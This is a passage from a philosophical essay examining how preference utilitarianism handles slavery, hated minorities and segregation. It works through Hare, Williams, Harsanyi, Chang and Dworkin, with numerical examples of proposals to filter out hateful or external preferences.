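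Nozick's story is awkward for anyone who thinks that a majority vote turns subjects into free people. It is more promising to say that a person stops being a slave when she can leave, or can appeal to someone who can overrule those in charge. Hare's definition of slavery already includes the lack of appeal, and Juba's slaves can't simply move away, so they depend on their rulers' continued goodwill.

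That kind of dependence can be dangerous even for slaves who hold high office. Ibrahim Pasha, enslaved as a boy, ran the Ottoman Empire for thirteen years as grand vizier to Sultan Suleiman, who had him strangled in 1536. A preference utilitarian can count the risk of such a fate, and the fear of it, against slavery. But the philosopher Philip Pettit and others in the republican tradition hold that a person with a master is unfree even if the master never harms her. Juba's rulers are reliably kind, so on this view its slaves are wronged in a way that no list of their frustrated preferences would include.

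Hare could reply that people's wish to have no master is one of their preferences, and that he has counted it at full strength. If the Camaicans cared more about having no master than about eating, they would not get into the boats. Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, also denies that freedom is a central value in itself and treats it as a means. His subtitle refers to "deep autonomy", which suggests that more matters than having choices open.

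The reply answers the objection that Hare ignored freedom. It is less effective against the view that a person's authority over her own life isn't just another good to trade against food. A starving person's willingness to accept a master is good evidence of how bad starvation is, but it does little to show that anyone else may make that trade for her.

### Does a condemnation based on facts go far enough?

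A related complaint is that Hare's condemnation of slavery is too weak because it would no longer hold if the facts were different. Frey (1984), in *Utility and Rights*, describes a similar worry about killing. A classical utilitarian who objects to a killing only because of its effects on other people has no objection when those effects are absent. He can say that they are usually present, but that may not be true in a particular case.

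Slavery is in one respect an easier case for utilitarians than killing, because a slave is alive to suffer from her condition and want it to end. The main objection therefore concerns her and not the bystanders. Even so, many people will feel that adding up her frustrations doesn't capture what is wrong with slavery. The philosopher Michael Sandel discusses Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who killed a cabin boy. He writes that anyone appalled by the killing will find it a "tepid complaint" that they overlooked some of the social costs. In natcphd's thread, a participant sympathetic to utilitarianism thought it absurd that anyone should need to study history before condemning slavery.

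But a condemnation can be severe even though it depends on facts. Putting arsenic in someone's tea is wrong because arsenic happens to kill people, and nobody thinks less badly of the poisoner because the wrong depends on that fact. The evidence that real slavery was terrible is about as strong as historical evidence gets. Hare's critics are right that his reasons don't apply to every imaginable case, but that is no reason for him to condemn real slavery less strongly.

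Rawls, who gave the slaveholder's gains no weight, seems better placed here. But he also allowed that slavery might be excusable for a time if it replaced something worse. He might therefore have tolerated Juba for a while, although he would have had to keep looking for a way to end slavery there. Hare would have to look for one only if ending slavery seemed likely to satisfy more preferences.

Bernard Williams thought that one person can't combine Hare's two levels of moral thinking. As quoted in *Moral Thinking and Common Morality*, he objected that a person can't see a situation through her moral feelings and also see it as the archangel does, since the archangel regards those feelings as devices for producing good results. An abolitionist who came to believe that her hatred of slavery was merely a useful habit might find it hard to keep hating slavery.

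The lie at the Berlin Wall is a partial answer, because people sometimes feel guilty about acts they are sure are right. But such guilt is easier to live with for a minute at a checkpoint than for a lifetime as a citizen of Juba. Sen and Williams also feared that two-level theories would suit a "Government House" in which an enlightened elite calculates and everyone else keeps to simple principles. Hare said he did not intend to divide the human race into archangels and proles. But Juba is divided in much that way, and his example depends on its elite calculating correctly and honestly.

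### Judging a theory by a case that never occurs

Hare thought that critics of utilitarianism relied too heavily on bizarre examples. In one, a sheriff hangs an innocent man and somehow knows that nobody will ever find out. In another, from Williams, a man can save nineteen innocent people by shooting a twentieth. Decent people feel horror at the thought of doing it, and Hare agreed that they should. But he said that moral intuitions are sound because they give good results in common cases, so it isn't surprising if they clash with utilitarianism in uncommon ones.

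This argument is serious when applied to Juba. People who have learned to detest slavery would recoil from Juba whether or not slavery there was wrong. Suppose that 95 in 100 would recoil if it was wrong, and 90 in 100 if it wasn't. One such person's reaction would then raise the odds that it is wrong by only about 6%. They may also find it hard to imagine Juba without picturing the whips and auctions of real plantations.

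Hare added that appeals to intuition depend on choosing the right audience. He said that in 1978 such appeals would not support liberal conclusions in a book published in South Africa. They would also have failed among South Carolina's planters.

However, the same doubts apply to the intuitions that make utilitarianism attractive, since people also learn from their upbringing that everyone's interests matter equally. Hare could say that his theory rests on the logic of the word "ought" rather than on moral intuition, but then he needs the derivation that LeBon sets out. If that derivation fails, he has to weigh the intuition that equally strong preferences should count equally against the intuition that nobody may own anybody else. He can't dismiss only the second as something people were taught.

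Hare also can't object to unreal cases in general, because he said in the same lecture that a moral judgement must apply to every exactly similar situation, including purely hypothetical ones. His advice to ignore rare cases concerns the choice of principles for everyday use. A claim about what ultimately makes acts right must also cover Juba, and Hare accepted this when he gave his verdict on the island.

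The main problem with Juba as a test is that its slaves are both unfree and better fed than the Camaicans. Someone who prefers Juba may just prefer having enough food. If both islands were equally prosperous, a preference utilitarian would almost always choose the free one, because most people want to be free and nothing would outweigh that wish.

Juba's rulers could separate the benefits of plantation life from slavery by letting any slave leave the plantations and stay on the island. If life on the plantations is as good as Hare supposes, most would remain, and they would no longer be slaves. Compulsion makes a difference only to those who would rather leave. A utilitarian might still defend it if the plantations would collapse once too many people left, so that everyone went hungry even though each had good reason to leave. But free countries face similar problems, which they usually manage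 with taxes and contracts. A utilitarian should want to free the slaves if those methods would work in Juba. Otherwise, Hare has to accept forcing workers to stay against their will to prevent losses to the others.

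## A hated minority: many mild preferences against a few strong ones

Slavery satisfies more preferences than freedom in Juba even though nobody there hates the slaves. In a case from Bernard Williams, the only thing that counts against the victims is other people's hatred. Williams presented it in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), where he argued against utilitarianism. J. J. C. Smart defended the theory in the other half.

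### Williams's minority and Hare's Nazi

Williams imagines a society with a small racial minority whose members do the other citizens no particular harm, and perhaps a little good. The other citizens are so prejudiced that they find the sight of the group, and even the knowledge that it is there, very disagreeable. Someone proposes removing the minority, and programmes to change the majority's feelings would probably be slow and ineffective. Removal would make the minority suffer, but if the minority is small enough and the majority prejudiced enough, the majority's combined discomfort at its presence could still outweigh that suffering.

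The sum already includes everyone's preferences, so widening the moral circle would not help the minority, although it would have helped the enslaved people of South Carolina. The minority's members lose because the people who dislike them far outnumber them.

In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Hare considered a harsher case, a Nazi who wants to have no Jews around. Hare treated moral ideals as desires, to be weighed along with everyone else's. He therefore accepted that if the Nazi's desire were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering that satisfying it would cause, "it ought to be satisfied".

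Hare thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had such an intense desire. On his two-level view, people's horror at an imaginary super-Nazi is not good evidence against the theory. He argued similarly about sadists, giving three reasons why their desires would hardly ever prevail: the victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, sadists can often find other pleasures or even be cured, and letting them do what they want has enormous side effects.

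These are good reasons when one sadist faces one victim. They are weaker against Williams's majority, because its members' combined gain can exceed the victims' combined loss even if each member gains far less than each victim loses.

### How many haters it takes

In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), the legal scholar Howard Chang objected that the Nazis don't need extraordinary desires if there are enough of them. However little each Nazi gains and however much each Jew suffers, he argued, at some ratio of Nazis to Jews the total gain would exceed the total suffering. Harsanyi had made the same point in a 1988 essay on Hare.

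Suppose each hater gains 1 unit if the minority is removed and each of its members loses 1,000. With h haters and v victims, the total favours removal if

h × 1 > v × 1,000,

which means more than 1,000 haters for each victim. If each victim lost a million units instead, removal would need more than a million haters per victim. A larger loss raises the threshold, but no finite loss protects a victim from every possible majority.

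A utilitarian might respond by giving hateful preferences less weight than others. The table shows the effect in a country of 10 million people where everyone outside the minority hates it.

| Weight of a hateful preference | Haters needed per victim | Largest minority the sum would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Full | More than 1,000 | 9,990 people |
| One tenth | More than 10,000 | 999 people |
| One hundredth | More than 100,000 | 99 people |
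| One thousandth | More than 1,000,000 | 9 people |
| None | No number is enough | Nobody |

Discounting protects larger minorities but leaves the smallest ones exposed, and these are usually the least able to defend themselves. Chang therefore concludes that a theory must exclude such preferences entirely.

Someone might object that people would mind nine unwelcome neighbours much less than nine thousand. Suppose, then, that each hater gains a ten-thousandth of a unit for every person removed. Each person removed loses 1,000 units, while 10 million haters together gain 1,000. With more than 10 million haters, removal produces a net gain whether the minority has nine members or nine thousand. The threshold is now a number of haters instead of a ratio, but a large enough majority can still exceed it.

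Chang reports that Hare thought the necessary ratio would border on fantasy. We can check this using Harsanyi's way of measuring preferences. If a hater gains a thousandth of what a victim loses, he should be willing to accept about a 1 in 1,000 risk of suffering the victim's fate himself to be rid of the minority.

When Hitler came to power in 1933, there were roughly 130 other Germans for each Jewish one. For the murder of Germany's Jews to have increased total preference satisfaction, the average non-Jewish German would have had to be willing to accept a risk of about 1 in 130 of being murdered to live in a country without Jews. That is very hard to believe, even of a country with so many antisemites. The calculation also ignores everyone else who suffered because of the murders. Hare was almost certainly right that the actual Nazis' preferences were not strong enough to outweigh those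 of their victims.

But if there are 100,000 haters for each victim, the same test requires each hater to accept a risk of only about 1 in 100,000, roughly that of a long car journey. Many of them might well accept it to be rid of a group they detested. The preferences against a tiny, widely hated sect could therefore outweigh the sect's own, even if nobody's desire to be rid of it were fanatical.

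### Ordinary prejudice

Chang also thinks Hare was wrong to treat this as a problem about fantastic cases. Governments have to decide whether to restrict immigration or raise trade barriers, and whether the law may treat people differently because of their race or sexuality. When such a decision is close, counting even weak racist or xenophobic preferences could determine the result.

For example, suppose a city is choosing a site for a refugee hostel. A central site would be worth 50 units more to the refugees because it is near jobs and doctors, while a site on the edge of town would save taxpayers 40. The central site is better by 10. But if 20,000 residents each dislike seeing refugees by a thousandth of a unit, they add 20 to the other side, and the hostel goes to the edge of town. Nobody's desire is intense, and a city might easily face this choice.

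American courts have refused to let prejudice count in this way. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), which Chang cites, the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had married a man of another race. The Court said that private biases may be beyond the law's reach, but the law "cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect".

Bentham considered the treatment of a real hated minority two centuries before Chang. In *Offences Against One's Self*, written around 1785 but not published until the twentieth century, Bentham (1978) looked for a reason to punish sex between men, then a hanging offence in England. He had been "tormenting [him]self for years" to find a sufficient one, and could find none in the principle of utility. He reasoned that the partners were willing, so neither was hurt, and that nobody else had anything to fear, since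 it involved only people who chose it.

Bentham then tested the usual arguments for punishing sex between men against the facts. Montesquieu had suggested that it weakened men, but Bentham pointed out that it was common among the soldiers of ancient Greece and Rome. Voltaire had written that it would destroy the human race if it became general. Bentham replied that this was much truer of celibacy, so if concern for population justified burning these men alive, monks ought to be roasted over a slow fire.

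Bentham opened the essay by checking for pain to the partners, alarm in the community and the danger of a bad example. He did not count other people's disgust, although he seems to have shared it, since he called such practices "abominations". If he had counted mild disgust in several million people, he would have had to weigh it against the interests of a small number of men at risk of hanging. The men's interests might still have outweighed the disgust, because hanging is such a great loss, but the result would have depended on how many people were disgusted and how strongly.

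### Hoping that the hatred will fade

Hare also gave a more practical reply, writing in 1988 that in all actual cases it is better to push institutions toward ending harmful desires, and hope that the people who have them will soon change. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell similarly suggested that a policy that frustrates people's present preferences may change them, and that welfare may then rise in the long run.

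This is sensible advice for a government, and it changes the sum. Suppose the hater's 1 unit is the benefit of living without the minority, spread evenly over 50 years. If better schooling and everyday contact would end the hatred in ten years, removing the minority spares him only ten years of annoyance, which is worth 0.2 units. It would then take more than 5,000 haters to outweigh each victim, instead of more than 1,000.

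The prospect of change therefore works like a discount of four-fifths, and has the same weakness as any other discount. Chang argues that making the wrongness of genocide depend on whether the killers' preferences can change is no more plausible than making it depend on how many killers there are. He thinks we would still oppose satisfying a hatred that turned out to be permanent. Williams also stipulated in his story that the majority would be slow to change.

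Hare's two replies defend what his theory recommends in practice better than they defend its reasons. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, reviewing Hare's *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, thought it very unlikely that Hare's utilitarianism would justify obvious atrocities in practice. But he doubted that Hare had correctly explained people's moral convictions, even those the theory supports. Someone told that expelling a minority is wrong because too few people would enjoy it may well agree that it is wrong but reject the reason.

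### Leaving hatred out of the sum

Harsanyi's remedy was to give no weight to preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that our moral commitments to others rest on general goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill toward one person may require us to help him get what he wants, but no amount of it can oblige us to help him hurt a third person "out of sheer sadism, ill will, or malice".

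Harsanyi holds that a person who hates others remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". His need for food, work and safety counts as much as anyone's, but his wish to see others suffer doesn't count at all. In Williams's case, excluding such wishes reduces the majority's gain to zero and leaves the minority's loss unchanged, so the size of the majority no longer matters.

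The filter also distinguishes between outcomes with the same total utility. Chang retells an example from Amartya Sen in which the government either taxes a rich person to help a poor one or lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Each person ends up with the same utility either way. A welfarist has to call the two outcomes equally good, but Harsanyi can count the poor person's gain from the money and refuse to count his gain from the torture.

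Harsanyi's argument is hard to reconcile with his other route to utilitarianism, in which someone with an equal chance of being anyone chooses between societies. If she cares only about getting what she will turn out to want, she has to consider that she might be one of the haters. With more than 1,000 haters per victim, expelling the minority is a good gamble for her. She can reach Harsanyi's conclusion only by ignoring some of what she would gain, and she has no self-interested reason to do that.

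The philosopher Eric Rakowski made a related complaint about a broader filter, that it abandons the idea behind utilitarianism. Chang answers that this depends on what the idea is. The complaint is correct if the idea is to adopt whatever principles self-interested people would choose without knowing their own desires or abilities, as in Harsanyi's equal-chance test. But if the idea is to show equal concern for everyone, refusing to count a wish that some people should suffer is a way of doing that. This defence of the filter is reasonable, but it makes equal concern the foundation of the theory, so preferences matter only as far as they are compatible with it.

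Williams proposed a different reason for not counting the majority's feelings. By utilitarian standards, it is irrational to be distressed by harmless people, and a thorough utilitarian who noticed such distress in himself would try to discount it. It seems unreasonable for him to give it full weight when other people feel it. So the utilitarian should ignore any distress that people feel only because of views that are irrational by utilitarian standards.

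Williams wanted to show what else the principle would remove, not to rescue the theory. The man who can save nineteen people by shooting a twentieth will probably feel terrible if he shoots. On a utilitarian view he has done the right thing, so his guilt is as irrational as the majority's prejudice and should also count for nothing. A utilitarian who ignores hatred because it is irrational therefore has to ignore a good deal of conscience as well. Harsanyi's filter avoids this result, since guilt is not malice.

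### Does the hater really gain anything?

Smart saw no need for a filter. He imagined a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that other people are in terrible pain, and is delighted by the thought. Smart judged this universe better than one with nobody in it, and better than one whose only inhabitant grieves over the same imaginary victims, because the sadist is happy and has nobody to harm.

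Smart admitted that it is hard not to feel repelled by a sadist's pleasure, but he offered an explanation. If we had received an electric shock whenever we tasted cheese as children, we would find cheese disgusting even when it was harmless. Similarly, he argued, sadists in our world always do harm, so we have come to dislike their pleasure as well as its effects. He concluded that no pleasure is bad in itself.

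A preference utilitarian might judge this universe differently. The sadist wants real people to suffer, and none are suffering, so he is not getting what he wants, apart from any pleasure he wants to feel. The majority in Williams's society, however, would get what it wants. Even if Smart is right that our disgust comes from experience of harmful sadists, it does not follow that satisfying a real majority's hatred is a reason for expelling real people.

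Another way to defend the sum is to deny that people benefit from cruel pleasures. The philosopher Geoffrey Scarre argued that well-being requires self-respect, self-respect requires respect for others, and sadists lack respect for others. Law (2008), in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!*, replied that a racist can respect himself for being an honest businessman and a good father. He may still benefit from degrading other people, even if he would be better off recognising their humanity.

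Law compares three people near a public torture session. The first is a decent person who is sickened by it. The second is a sadist who watches and enjoys it. The third is an equally hardened sadist who would have loved it but walks past without noticing. The decent person may well have the best life of the three. But the sadist who watched seems slightly better off than the one who missed it, and if so, cruel pleasure does benefit the person who feels it.

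If Law is right, a utilitarian can't justify the filter by saying that there was no benefit to count. The majority in Williams's case would be more comfortable without the minority, and Harsanyi then has to say that this comfort is a real benefit but gives the majority no moral claim. His argument from goodwill allows this because it concerns what we owe other people, not what is good for them.

Law also thinks that critics who imagine huge crowds of sadists are mainly objecting that a utilitarian counts even one sadist's pleasure in favour of the torture, rather than worrying that the crowd might win. The crowds make this objection vivid, but it applies even when the victim's side wins easily. Suppose a utilitarian opposes expelling a minority of 10,000 from a country of 10 million because the preferences against expulsion narrowly outweigh those in favour. That utilitarian has still treated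 the majority's contempt as a serious reason for expulsion. Harsanyi's filter fully answers this objection, but discounting cannot.

### What the filter leaves in

To apply the filter, a utilitarian has to know people's motives. Suppose two residents sign a petition against the refugee hostel, one because she dislikes refugees and the other because he expects more traffic. The petition would not show officials which motive each had. If officials ignore hateful reasons, people who dislike refugees will soon learn to complain about traffic instead, and some may sincerely believe that traffic is their concern.

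Prejudice can also affect the sum of preferences through people who are not prejudiced themselves. A homeowner may like her refugee neighbours but worry that other people's prejudice will lower the price of her house. A judge may fear that other children will bully a child whose stepfather is of another race. Neither has an antisocial preference, so Harsanyi's filter doesn't exclude their concerns, and the minority still loses because other people hate it.

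The filter also misses favouritism. Harsanyi originally counted people's greater concern for their own family and friends. A majority might wish the minority no harm but be very fond of its own members and want them to have the best jobs and houses. The effect could be much like that of hatred. Harsanyi later adopted Ronald Dworkin's wider filter, discussed in the next section.

Harsanyi's list may be too long, because it includes resentment, which victims of oppression often have good reason to feel. Someone whose neighbours drove her out of her home may want them to lose the property they took. If that wish comes from resentment, the filter removes it along with the neighbours' malice. Her wish to have her house back would still count, but treating her anger and their contempt as the same kind of defect seems to overlook the fact that they wronged her.

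The filter's most serious gap is that it doesn't prevent oppression without ill will. Suppose the 10 million citizens have nothing against the minority but want the land it lives on, perhaps for a reservoir that would make everyone's water cheaper. Each citizen outside the minority gains 1 unit and each member of the minority loses 1,000. Expelling up to 9,990 people again produces a net gain, and the filter removes none of the preferences behind it. A utilitarian could refuse to let such small gains add up, as the section on the utility monster discusses, but this would change how the theory adds and would have nothing to do with anyone's motives.

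The planter's wish for profit stays in the total for the same reason, and so does most of the demand for cheap cotton and cheap meat. The total therefore favors the victims of slavery and factory farming only if their losses outweigh these preferences and, for animals, only if people count those losses at all.

Harsanyi could say that malice is special because the malicious person wants the victim to suffer, whereas someone who wants cheap water sees the suffering as an unwelcome side effect. That difference is real and explains why we think worse of the malicious person, but it matters little to a family losing its home. Goodwill toward people who want cheap water doesn't obviously oblige anyone to help them drive out their neighbours either, so Harsanyi's argument seems to apply to more than malice. But he can't extend it to every preference that hurts someone, because almost every policy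 hurts someone and few preferences would be left to add up.

Harsanyi needed a rule for deciding which preferences deserve no weight, and he acknowledged in a footnote that he did not have one. He saw his ban on antisocial preferences as a special case of the German philosopher Leonard Nelson's view that we have to respect only legitimate interests. But Nelson had given no clear test for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, and Harsanyi wrote that a satisfactory theory of the difference would be "a major step forward". Such a theory would have to cover when people may take a minority's land for a reservoir and how much they must pay for it, which we can't determine by studying the citizens' motives.

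## A segregated law school: leaving out preferences about other people

Harsanyi's filter requires knowledge of people's motives, and it lets through oppression that involves no ill will. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a filter that depends instead on whose life a preference is about. He presented it in The New York Review of Books in 1976 with the case of Heman Sweatt, a black man rejected by the University of Texas Law School because state law reserved it for white students. The US Supreme Court ruled in Sweatt's favour in 1950 because the separate law school that Texas provided for black students was not as good.

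Dworkin asked how a utilitarian might have defended the Texas rule. An admissions committee with no prejudice of its own could have argued that the state's booming firms needed white lawyers and could not hire black ones without losing clients. It could have added that former students would give much less money to a school that admitted a black applicant. Dworkin thought it plausible that Texans' preferences just after the war favoured segregated law schools on balance, even allowing for how strongly some Texans wanted integration. If so, a utilitarian can't dismiss the case as fantasy, the way Hare dismissed the super-Nazi.

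### Personal and external preferences

Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant may support segregation because it improves his chance of a place, which is personal, or because he has contempt for black people, which is external. He may well have both preferences. Dworkin argued that utilitarians who add up preferences should count only the personal ones.

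Suppose an open competition would give five places to black applicants, and segregation would give those places to five white applicants instead. Each white applicant gains 20 units. Each black applicant loses 30, because no other law school in the state that will take them is nearly as good. Another 1,000 white residents, who will never apply, each prefer segregation by a tenth of a unit.

| Preferences counted | For segregation | Against | Result |
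|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 + 100 = 200 | 150 | Segregate |
| Personal only | 100 | 150 | Admit black applicants |

The 1,000 residents lose nothing of their own if the school admits black students. Dworkin's proposal leaves their opinion of those students out of the total.

External preferences can also be kind or high-minded. Someone who never swims may want the town to build a pool rather than a theatre because he admires athletes or thinks plays are immoral. Dworkin would leave out the preference in either case, so he excludes far more than Harsanyi's ban on malice and envy does.

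### Depending on other people's regard

Dworkin's first argument starts from the idea that utilitarianism seems fair because it counts people's preferences regardless of how popular those people are. If a town can afford a pool or a theatre but not both, a utilitarian asks how many people want each and how much they want it.

External preferences change this. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine that would benefit a black patient by 10 units and a white patient by 6. If we count only the two patients' own preferences, the black patient should get it. But if 100 healthy citizens each prefer, with a strength of 0.05, that white people come first, they add 5 units to the white patient's side, and he gets the dose by 11 to 10. The black patient needs the medicine more but doesn't get it, because other people think white patients should come first.

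In the pool example, Dworkin called including external preferences a "form of double counting", because each swimmer benefits from her own wish to swim and again from the wish of a neighbour who is pleased for her. Ng made much the same complaint about totals that include people's concern for one another.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in a 1979 article, reprinted in *Rights* (1992), that real double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. In the pool example, the swimmer and the neighbour each count once. Leaving out the neighbour would be "undercounting", which Hart thought was presumably just as bad. He added that "double counting" does not describe hostile preferences at all, since a person who wants to keep Sweatt out is not repeating anyone else's wish.

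Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), answered that preferences are not like votes. He imagined a woman, Sarah, whom many people love so much that they want her preferences to count twice. If one of them used his only vote for Sarah, he would have none left for himself. But if he tells a utilitarian what he wants for himself and that he also wants Sarah to do well, he gives up nothing and gains extra influence. When the utilitarian ignores his wish about Sarah, his wishes about his own life still count in full.

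That deals with the charge that the filter denies people like Sarah's admirers an equal share, but it doesn't show that counting their wish would be unfair to anyone else. Chang objects that by calling this "double counting", Dworkin assumes what he has to prove, because the wish is an illegitimate extra only if we have already decided that it should not count. Dworkin said he had meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument.

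Dworkin's real claim is that people are not treated as equals if what they get depends on how others regard them. Hart disagreed with this too. He argued that a minority that loses a fair count need not conclude that anyone thinks it inferior, since the result may mean only that it has too few supporters and should try to win more. The majority may even believe it is acting for the minority's good.

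Hart was thinking of the campaign to legalise sex between men in England, which succeeded in 1967 after several defeats. His reply suits disputes in which people can change their opponents' minds. It fits Sweatt's case badly, because the opinion that counted against him was about people like him, and Hart admitted that prejudice can stop a majority from listening to arguments. Dworkin's first argument is therefore convincing when a preference expresses contempt, but less convincing when it insults nobody, as with the non-swimmer who likes athletes.

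### Can a utilitarian be neutral about Nazism?

Dworkin's second argument concerns consistency. Suppose a Nazi wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, just because of who they are. A utilitarian might say that she counts only the fact that the Nazi will be disappointed, without granting that his theory is true. Dworkin thought that this answer fails, for the following reasons:

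1. As a theory of justice, utilitarianism holds that everyone's preferences have an equal claim to satisfaction.
2. The Nazi's theory denies this, so a utilitarian official must regard it as false and try to defeat it.
3. If the official also counts the Nazi's political preference, she must work to satisfy it as hard as she would work to satisfy any other preference of the same strength.
4. She can't have a duty to defeat the theory and also a duty to help it succeed.

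Tastes don't create this problem. A utilitarian can be neutral between people who like poetry and people who like push-pin, a simple children's game, because neither group has a theory about whose preferences matter. According to Dworkin, political preferences do involve such a theory, which puts them on the same level as utilitarianism itself.

Chang doubts that there is a strict contradiction. A utilitarian can believe the Nazi is wrong, try to change his mind, and still count his frustration until she succeeds. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) adds that if the Nazi's preference won the count, his policy would have a utilitarian justification, which would undermine his own reasons for it. Still, Chang thinks such a utilitarian is in an awkward position, because she becomes partly a political pollster who makes some people's lives worse to satisfy beliefs she considers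 false.

Another complaint is that the argument applies to every rival of utilitarianism, however decent. A follower of Rawls who wants institutions to do as much as possible for the worst off also rejects the utilitarian view of justice, so her preference must be excluded along with the Nazi's. Chang also notes that the argument covers too little in another way. People who simply feel more warmly towards others like themselves are not asserting a theory that utilitarianism could contradict. Dworkin said that the affection of Sarah's admirers intrudes on utilitarianism in the same way, but affection isn't a claim that could be true or false.

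Dworkin has a good answer to the complaint about Rawls. Replying to readers' letters in The New York Review of Books in July 1976, he wrote that there is nothing wrong with having external preferences, and that nobody could be a liberal without some. He objected only to treating their popularity as an argument. A welfare programme, for example, is no more justified in a country where most people approve of it than in one where most people disapprove. Rawls's follower can still try to persuade officials that the worst off should come first, but the officials can't count her approval among the programme's benefits.

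### Moral disapproval as a preference

The same answer applies to moral disapproval. Suppose 1,000 people think it wrong for two men to have sex in private, and each would prefer a ban by a tenth of a unit. If each man would lose 40 units under a ban, a utilitarian who counts every preference should support it by 100 units to 80. Tomasik, who counts moral convictions along with other preferences, would have to accept such a result. Bentham left other people's disgust out of his calculation without giving a rule for doing so, and Dworkin's filter provides one.

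Adding up disapproval also misrepresents what the 1,000 people are saying. They ask for a ban because they claim the men are doing wrong, not because it would please them, and the way to answer that claim is to ask whether it is true.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron proposes a similar filter for a different reason. In *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, Baron (1996) asks which moral norms each of us would endorse if we had no moral commitments yet, and argues that we would endorse norms that help us achieve our nonmoral goals. On this approach, the theory is supposed to evaluate moral convictions, so including them in the calculation at the start would be circular. This reason applies to all moral convictions, hostile or not, including those of Rawls's followers and of Nazis.

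### Filters on inputs

Dworkin's and Harsanyi's proposals are both what Robert Goodin calls input filters. In his 1986 essay *Laundering preferences*, Goodin explained the need for such filters by contrasting what a starving person gains from a meal with what he gains from indulging his sadism. The contrast is like Sen's between the tax and the torture.

Whoever designs a filter could easily build in the moral views they already hold. Chang reports that Goodin responds by looking for reasons to exclude preferences within the practice of adding them up. If we chose that practice for a purpose, some preferences may be incompatible with that purpose. For instance, someone who adds up preferences because everybody matters equally has a reason to exclude the wish that black applicants should matter less.

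Chang defends Dworkin's filter on this ground, as he does Harsanyi's, without relying on either of Dworkin's arguments. He would exclude preferences based on selective affection as well as those based on contempt, because public policy should not reflect nepotism or tribal loyalty. This defense is better than the one based on the supposed contradiction, since it covers Sarah's admirers. But, as with Harsanyi's filter, the defense works only for people who value preferences because they value equality.

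### A parent's love and a reformer's wish

The filter excludes a parent's wish for a child to do well. That seems right when two sick children would benefit equally from one dose of medicine, since a child with adoring parents shouldn't have a stronger claim than an orphan. But suppose a town has to choose between buying medicine for a sick child and repairing a road. The repair is worth 12 units to drivers, the medicine is worth 10 to the child, and her parents' wish for her recovery is worth 5. Counting the parents' wish changes the better choice from the road to the medicine. It is strange to say that the parents' concern for their daughter has no bearing on how much is at stake.

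The parents could say that they also want to avoid grief in their own lives. But a segregationist could say that he wants to avoid the disgust he would feel at seeing black students on campus. Chang points out that Dworkin did not specify which goods count as a person's own. With a broad enough definition, any external preference can be redescribed as a personal one. A strict definition excludes the segregationist's disgust, but it also excludes the parents' grief.

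Reformers' preferences are external too. Suppose that in a society of 100 people, 5 are enslaved and lose 30 units each, while 80 gain 2 units each from cheap goods. Another 5 gain nothing themselves, but they despise the slaves, and each has a preference for slavery of 4 units. The remaining 10 are abolitionists, and each has a preference for freeing the slaves of 5 units.

| Preferences counted | For slavery | Against | Result |
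|---|---|---|---|
| All | 160 + 20 = 180 | 150 + 50 = 200 | Abolish |
| All except contempt | 160 | 150 + 50 = 200 | Abolish |
| Personal only | 160 | 150 | Keep |

Leaving out preferences based on contempt for the slaves strengthens the case for abolition. Leaving out the abolitionists' preferences as well reverses the result, because the slaves are too few to outweigh the people who buy cheap goods. If there were more contempt and fewer abolitionists, leaving out both would help the slaves instead. Whether excluding all preferences about other people protects a minority depends on whether more people are hostile or sympathetic to it.

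A utilitarian could exclude hostile preferences and keep friendly ones, but then anyone as popular as Sarah gets more than her share. Dworkin would say that slavery is wrong however many abolitionists there are, and that the abolitionists should win because they are right. He can say this because he also accepts what he called "ideal arguments", which appeal directly to justice rather than to what people want. He used one to defend a law school in Washington State that favored minority applicants, arguing that a more equal society is better even if its citizens prefer inequality. But someone who thinks that right and wrong depend only on preferences cannot use ideal arguments, so once she excludes the abolitionists' preferences, she has to accept the total of 160 to 150.

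Chang thinks Dworkin goes too far in another direction by excluding preferences about one's own life that rest on moral beliefs. Suppose an environmentalist spends an hour a week recycling. The work takes 3 units of effort, and she gets 5 units of satisfaction from doing what she thinks is right. If the satisfaction doesn't count, a planner should regard her recycling as a loss of 3 units and look for ways to stop her, unless it benefits others enough. Chang would count moral beliefs when they concern how a person wants to live, and exclude them when they concern how other people should live. That seems a clear improvement, and it protects Sweatt just as well.

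### Self-interest in segregation

The filter keeps the white applicant's wish for a better chance of a place. In the law school example, this was not enough to justify segregation, because each black applicant lost 30 units. But if Texas improved the separate school until each black applicant lost only 15 units by going there, the personal preferences would favour segregation by 100 to 75, even with contempt excluded from the total.

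One might reply that the white applicants' interest gives them no reason to exclude people by race, since they would benefit just as much if the school rejected five applicants whose surnames began with B. Texas could seriously consider racial exclusion only because so many people were prejudiced. This is a good objection to the policy, but it concerns why the proposal was made, and the filter applies only to the preferences for and against it.

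Dworkin therefore needed a further test. He held that a utilitarian argument for disadvantaging a despised group is unfair unless the same disadvantage would have been justified without the prejudice. He thought nobody could ever show that where prejudice is as widespread as it was in Texas.

### When the two kinds can't be separated

Dworkin proposed this test mainly because many preferences are both personal and external. A white student may prefer white classmates. This preference looks personal because it concerns his own company, but he often has it only because he looks down on black people. If officials count it, the black applicant loses because of others' contempt, just as if the officials had counted that contempt directly.

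The same is true of the committee's economic arguments. A firm that refuses to hire black lawyers may care only about profit, but its profit depends on its clients' prejudice. Unlike Harsanyi's original filter, Dworkin's test excludes the firm's preference and the homeowner's worry that prejudice against her refugee neighbours will lower the price of her house.

Dworkin acknowledged that the test has limits. Suppose a government lets unemployment rise to reduce inflation, and prejudiced employers dismiss black workers first. Prejudice makes the policy worse for black workers, but the argument for the policy doesn't rely on prejudice, so this test doesn't rule the policy out.

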